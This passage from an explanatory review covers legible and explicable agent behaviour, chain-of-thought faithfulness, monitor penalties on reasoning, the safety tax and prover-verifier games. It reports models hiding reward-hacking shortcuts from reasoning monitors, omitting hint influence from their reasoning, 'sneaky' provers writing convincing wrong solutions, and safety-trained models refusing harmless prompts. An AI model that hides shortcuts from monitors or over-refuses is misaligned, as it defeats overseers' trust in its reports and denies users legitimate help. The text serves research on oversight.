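*Legible* behaviour reveals what the agent is trying to do. Miura and Zilberstein (2020), in *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments*, assume that an observer updates their belief about the agent's goal after each action, and that the observer thinks the agent is more likely to take actions that are good for its goal:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, e^{\beta Q^{*}_{\theta}(s,a)}$$

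Here b(θ) is the observer's belief that the goal is θ, Q* is the value of the action for that goal, and β is how rational the observer thinks the agent is. This simplified form leaves out a scaling factor for each goal and the evidence from where the agent ends up. The agent's reward increases as the observer's belief gets closer to the truth.

Suppose a drone is flying towards two houses and could be delivering to either. Flying straight ahead is equally good for both, so an observer learns nothing about the destination from it. Veering left early loses 0.2 points if the package is for the left house and 2 points if it is for the right one. If β is 1 and the scaling factors are equal by symmetry, veering left raises the observer's belief in the left house from 50% to about 86%.

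Miura and Zilberstein show that the most legible policy can earn arbitrarily less reward than the optimal one. In their example, a car approaches a junction where another driver is waiting to turn across its path. By speeding up, the car shows that it won't give way. But if legibility is its only aim, it may not stop when a car in front slows down. Miura and Zilberstein therefore limit how much value the agent may give up on each step. If the limit is 0.2 points and γ is 0.99, the total loss can still reach 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20 points. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) also notes that agents almost always need to balance legibility with plan efficiency.

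Making an agent's goal clear from its behaviour (legibility) can conflict with making its behaviour match what people expect (explicability). According to *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), a path reveals a goal only if it is surprising at first and makes sense once the observer knows the goal. The same mathematics can produce paths that point towards a false goal, so a person's confidence about an agent's goal is not evidence that they are right.

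Under a legibility reward, an agent may also gain little by reaching the goal once the observer has guessed it. In one test in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), the legibility reward produced a policy that reliably finished the task only when combined with another reward, whereas the explicability reward did so alone.

### When safety and expectations agree

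Safety and explicability support each other when the person knows about the danger. Someone who can see that the cup is full expects the robot to use B, so the safe choice needs no explanation. This is no longer true if the person doesn't know about the danger, as with the napkin and the vase, or overestimates it, as with the cliff. An overcautious person expects behaviour that is safe but slow, so the limit on lost return matters more than the cost budget.

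When a robot acts as people expect, it also leaves any mistaken beliefs about it uncorrected. If it moves a vase out of the way without comment, the user still doesn't know that it can't reach around one. A short warning that the cup is full might prevent the user from knocking it over, but the robot can't prevent that by choosing where to put the box.

All these methods depend on a model of the person, but errors in that model affect each method differently. SEP and SEPS check safety against the agent's own model or its measured costs, so a wrong model of the person makes the robot's behaviour surprising without loosening its safety limits. A weighted sum has no such protection, so a robot that overestimates how strongly the person prefers A may put the box beside the full cup. Legible behaviour is riskier still because other people may act on what they infer from it, as when a driver misreads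 an accelerating car and turns in front of it.

SEP and SEPS assume that the designer already has the model of the person. Designers could learn it from people's feedback, but *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases* warns that biased feedback can make an agent deviate from its original purpose. For example, someone who prefers whatever is quickest might rate A highly even after learning that the cup is full. A robot that learned only from those ratings would mistake that preference for an expectation, and could not tell that warning the person would be more useful than complying.

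## Language models trained by reinforcement: safety penalties and written reasoning

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can write warnings and give reasons for its answers. People therefore ask the same question about it as about a drone, which is whether safety training makes its behaviour easier to explain. In reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far, each action adds a fragment of text, and the policy is the network that gives every possible fragment a probability. The training rewards the finished answer, for example if the answer is a program that passes its tests.

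### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many recent models write a chain of thought before they answer, and people often read it as an explanation. One advantage over a post hoc explanation, such as a SHAP score, is that the policy itself writes the chain of thought before answering, so it can influence the answer. But a reward for correct answers doesn't require the chain of thought to mention everything that influenced the answer.

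Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a test of whether models' written reasoning leaves out things that influenced their answers. The researchers added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

The text can also include steps that made little difference. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measure a step's importance in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* by its advantage, the change in expected reward from including it. If a model answers correctly in 50% of attempts that continue from just before a step and in 80% that continue from just after it, the step's advantage is 0.3. They asked other language models to identify the important steps from the text. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best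 score that the noise in the advantage estimates allows.

### A penalty on the answer or on the reasoning

An essay on this kind of training, *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought*, divides the reward into two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

The answer part of the reward depends only on the final output. The reasoning part depends only on the written reasoning, and can include a penalty when a monitor finds a plan to cheat.

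Suppose a model earns 1 point for writing a program that passes a set of tests. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, while a shortcut, such as copying the expected results into the program, always passes. The table shows the average reward with a 0.8-point penalty for any shortcut the grader can see.

| What the model does | No penalty | Grader reads the program | Grader reads the reasoning |
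|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

An honest attempt gets the highest reward if the grader reads the program, but if the grader reads only the reasoning, the model gets the highest reward by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

Something similar happened at Google, in a small training run that put pressure directly on the written reasoning and was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from the company's October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model:

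| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | up 26% |
| Shortcut-related terms in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model's reasoning would have made it seem to be improving, but its solutions suggest that it was taking more shortcuts. If the features in the top row track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The reasoning mentioned about 89 of the original 100 and about 80 of the 126, so the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. The 61% fall in terminology therefore overstates the fall in the number of shortcuts mentioned, perhaps because the reasoning discussed the ones it still mentioned more briefly.

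The share of shortcuts that the reasoning covered fell from 89% to 64%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the frequency of such terms stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the fall. This evidence compares only two runs, and it depends on how well Google could identify shortcuts that the reasoning left out.

Such pressure can also arise by accident, as it repeatedly did at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that misleading reasoning could make intentional misbehaviour look accidental, and that later models could partly inherit the habit if developers use the affected models to start their training. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's stated policy, which is to avoid using the output of its reasoning monitors as a training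 signal.

A language model's explanation is part of the policy's output, so a reward can change the explanation without changing the behaviour. A drone's SHAP scores or surrogate tree are produced by a separate method after training, so a penalty of this kind can change them only by changing the policy. The closest parallel among the smaller agents is DIGR, which trained a policy to have cleaner saliency maps, and there too the penalty may have hidden some weaknesses instead of removing them.

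Training can also make the explanation more complete. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge hints that pointed to wrong answers, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded it for following such hints. Afterwards, its reasoning mentioned the hint's influence 94% of the time, compared with 10% for a model without the extra training. Only 6% of its responses followed a hint without mentioning it, compared with 88% for the other model. These figures imply that both models followed the hints in nearly every response, so the extra training did not stop the behaviour.

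### The price in reasoning ability

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but it can also make the model worse at unrelated problems. Researchers call this loss the *safety tax*. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it as

$$T = \max\{0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\}$$

where J is the average score on harmless reasoning tasks, θ₀ is the model before safety training and θ is the model after it.

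They measured the tax for several training methods in November 2026. Two of these, the general-purpose algorithms PPO and GRPO, used a single safety score for the whole response. SAVeR² uses four separate rewards, which cover whether the reasoning assesses the request for harm, whether the reasoning and the answer are both free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer is useful. The table shows results for models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. The "general ability" column is the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge.

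| Model | Safe answers | Safe reasoning | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, before safety training | 71.8% | 24.6% | 65.5% |
| with PPO | 97.4% | 46.0% | 62.1% |
| with GRPO | 98.8% | 27.3% | 61.8% |
| with SAVeR² | 98.9% | 77.9% | 64.8% |
| 14 billion, before safety training | 85.1% | 38.4% | 73.4% |
| with PPO | 98.3% | 12.3% | 72.2% |
| with GRPO | 99.9% | 40.9% | 72.5% |
| with SAVeR² | 99.8% | 76.3% | 73.8% |

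With a single score, nearly all the answers became safe, but most of the reasoning did not. PPO made the larger model's reasoning much less safe. So safety training can improve a model's behaviour while worsening the text that people read as its explanation.

SAVeR² improved both, but its rewards act on the written reasoning, as the pressure in Google's run did. A high score shows that the text contains a suitable safety assessment, but not that the assessment led to the answer, because the model also earns reward for text that merely agrees with an answer it would have given anyway.

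To limit the tax, SAVeR² compares two directions in which training could change the model's weights. One, g_s, improves safety, and the other, g_r, improves general reasoning. If they conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety update:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

For example, if g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−0.6, 0.8), the corrected update is (0, 0.8), which still improves safety but no longer moves against reasoning. This treats reasoning ability as a constraint on each step, whereas a weighted sum would let a large gain in safety outweigh a loss in reasoning. The guarantee is approximate because it ignores the curvature of the objective, and small losses can accumulate over many steps.

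Sun and colleagues say the method effectively eliminates the tax. The averages mostly support this, but the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the coding test LiveCodeBench fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. A 671-billion-parameter model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

The definition of the tax also leaves out refusals of harmless requests. On three sets of harmless prompts, most of which superficially resemble harmful ones, the model refused 4.7% before safety training and 47.7% after SAVeR². Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3%, but the average safety score fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. A user who wants to know why the model refused a harmless question may get a well-organised safety assessment that reaches the wrong conclusion.

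The safety tax can be much larger when a model learns from written examples instead of rewards. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B on three existing sets of safety examples. Before this training, its average accuracy on four reasoning tests was 57.8% and its average safety score was 38.3%.

| Safety examples | Safety, original examples | Accuracy, original examples | Safety, reworded examples | Accuracy, reworded examples |
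|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 99.5% | 18.5% | 96.3% | 48.7% |
| STAR-1 | 98.4% | 40.7% | 98.1% | 44.1% |
| R1-ACT | 98.4% | 21.1% | 98.4% | 42.3% |

Xie and colleagues suspected that the damage came from training the model on text unlike its own, so they had it restate the examples in its own words, filtered out the bad rewrites and trained it on the rest. This recovered 3 to 30 points of accuracy with little or no loss of safety, but did not recover another 9 to 16 points.

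The size of the safety tax depends on more than the safety examples. Sun and colleagues also tested STAR-1 on their 7-billion-parameter model, which lost about 4 points of general ability, compared with 17 for s1.1-7B. The models, tests and training settings all differed. Xie and colleagues credit a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues with identifying the safety tax in reasoning models, and no single percentage has emerged since then that designers could use for planning.

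### The price of an answer that others can check

Researchers can also reward a model for solutions that a weaker reader can check, and this too can lower accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, measured the loss on school mathematics problems with a small model, Llama-2-7b-chat:

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| For correct answers only | 57.0% |
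| For correct answers that a weaker model can check | 22.3% |
| For correct answers, with a separate model that rewrites them to be checkable | 56.9% |

The method behind the 22.3% figure is the *prover-verifier game*, which Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, developed at OpenAI for mathematical reasoning. It works in rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
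2. A larger model, the prover, learns to convince the verifier. In its "helpful" role it earns reward for convincing solutions that are correct, and in its "sneaky" role for convincing solutions that are wrong.
3. The next verifier also trains on the solutions from earlier rounds, so it learns to catch the errors that fooled its predecessors.

Kirchner and colleagues call the resulting quality legibility, meaning that a reader can check the solution, not that it reveals a goal. They tested it on people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training rewarded the prover only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. After the prover-verifier game, people judged the helpful solutions about as well as those of the starting model. The prover also solved more problems than it had at the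 start, but its accuracy was about 60%, compared with 80% for training on correctness alone.

The method is sensitive to the size of the verifier. It worked when the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by training compute. Training became unstable with a verifier a tenth of that size, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

Another possible cause of Kim and Lee's larger loss is that their prover had to write its checkable solution without first working through the problem. Their remedy is to train one model, the solver, only for correct answers, and then train a second, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions in a checkable form. The translator's final answer matched the solver's on 99.8% of test problems. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of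 Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a solution can read well and make sense at each step, yet skip critical reasoning that only a stronger model could fill in.

The translator resembles a surrogate fitted to a drone's policy. Its 99.8% agreement is a kind of fidelity to the final answers, but not to the steps that led to them. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish explaining a model's reasoning, whether right or wrong, from letting a reader verify its solution. For a school mathematics problem, verification may be all the reader needs. But if the solver had copied its answer from a hint, the translator could still write a correct, checkable proof that didn't mention the hint. An investigator would have to examine the solver's own reasoning, which might not mention it either.
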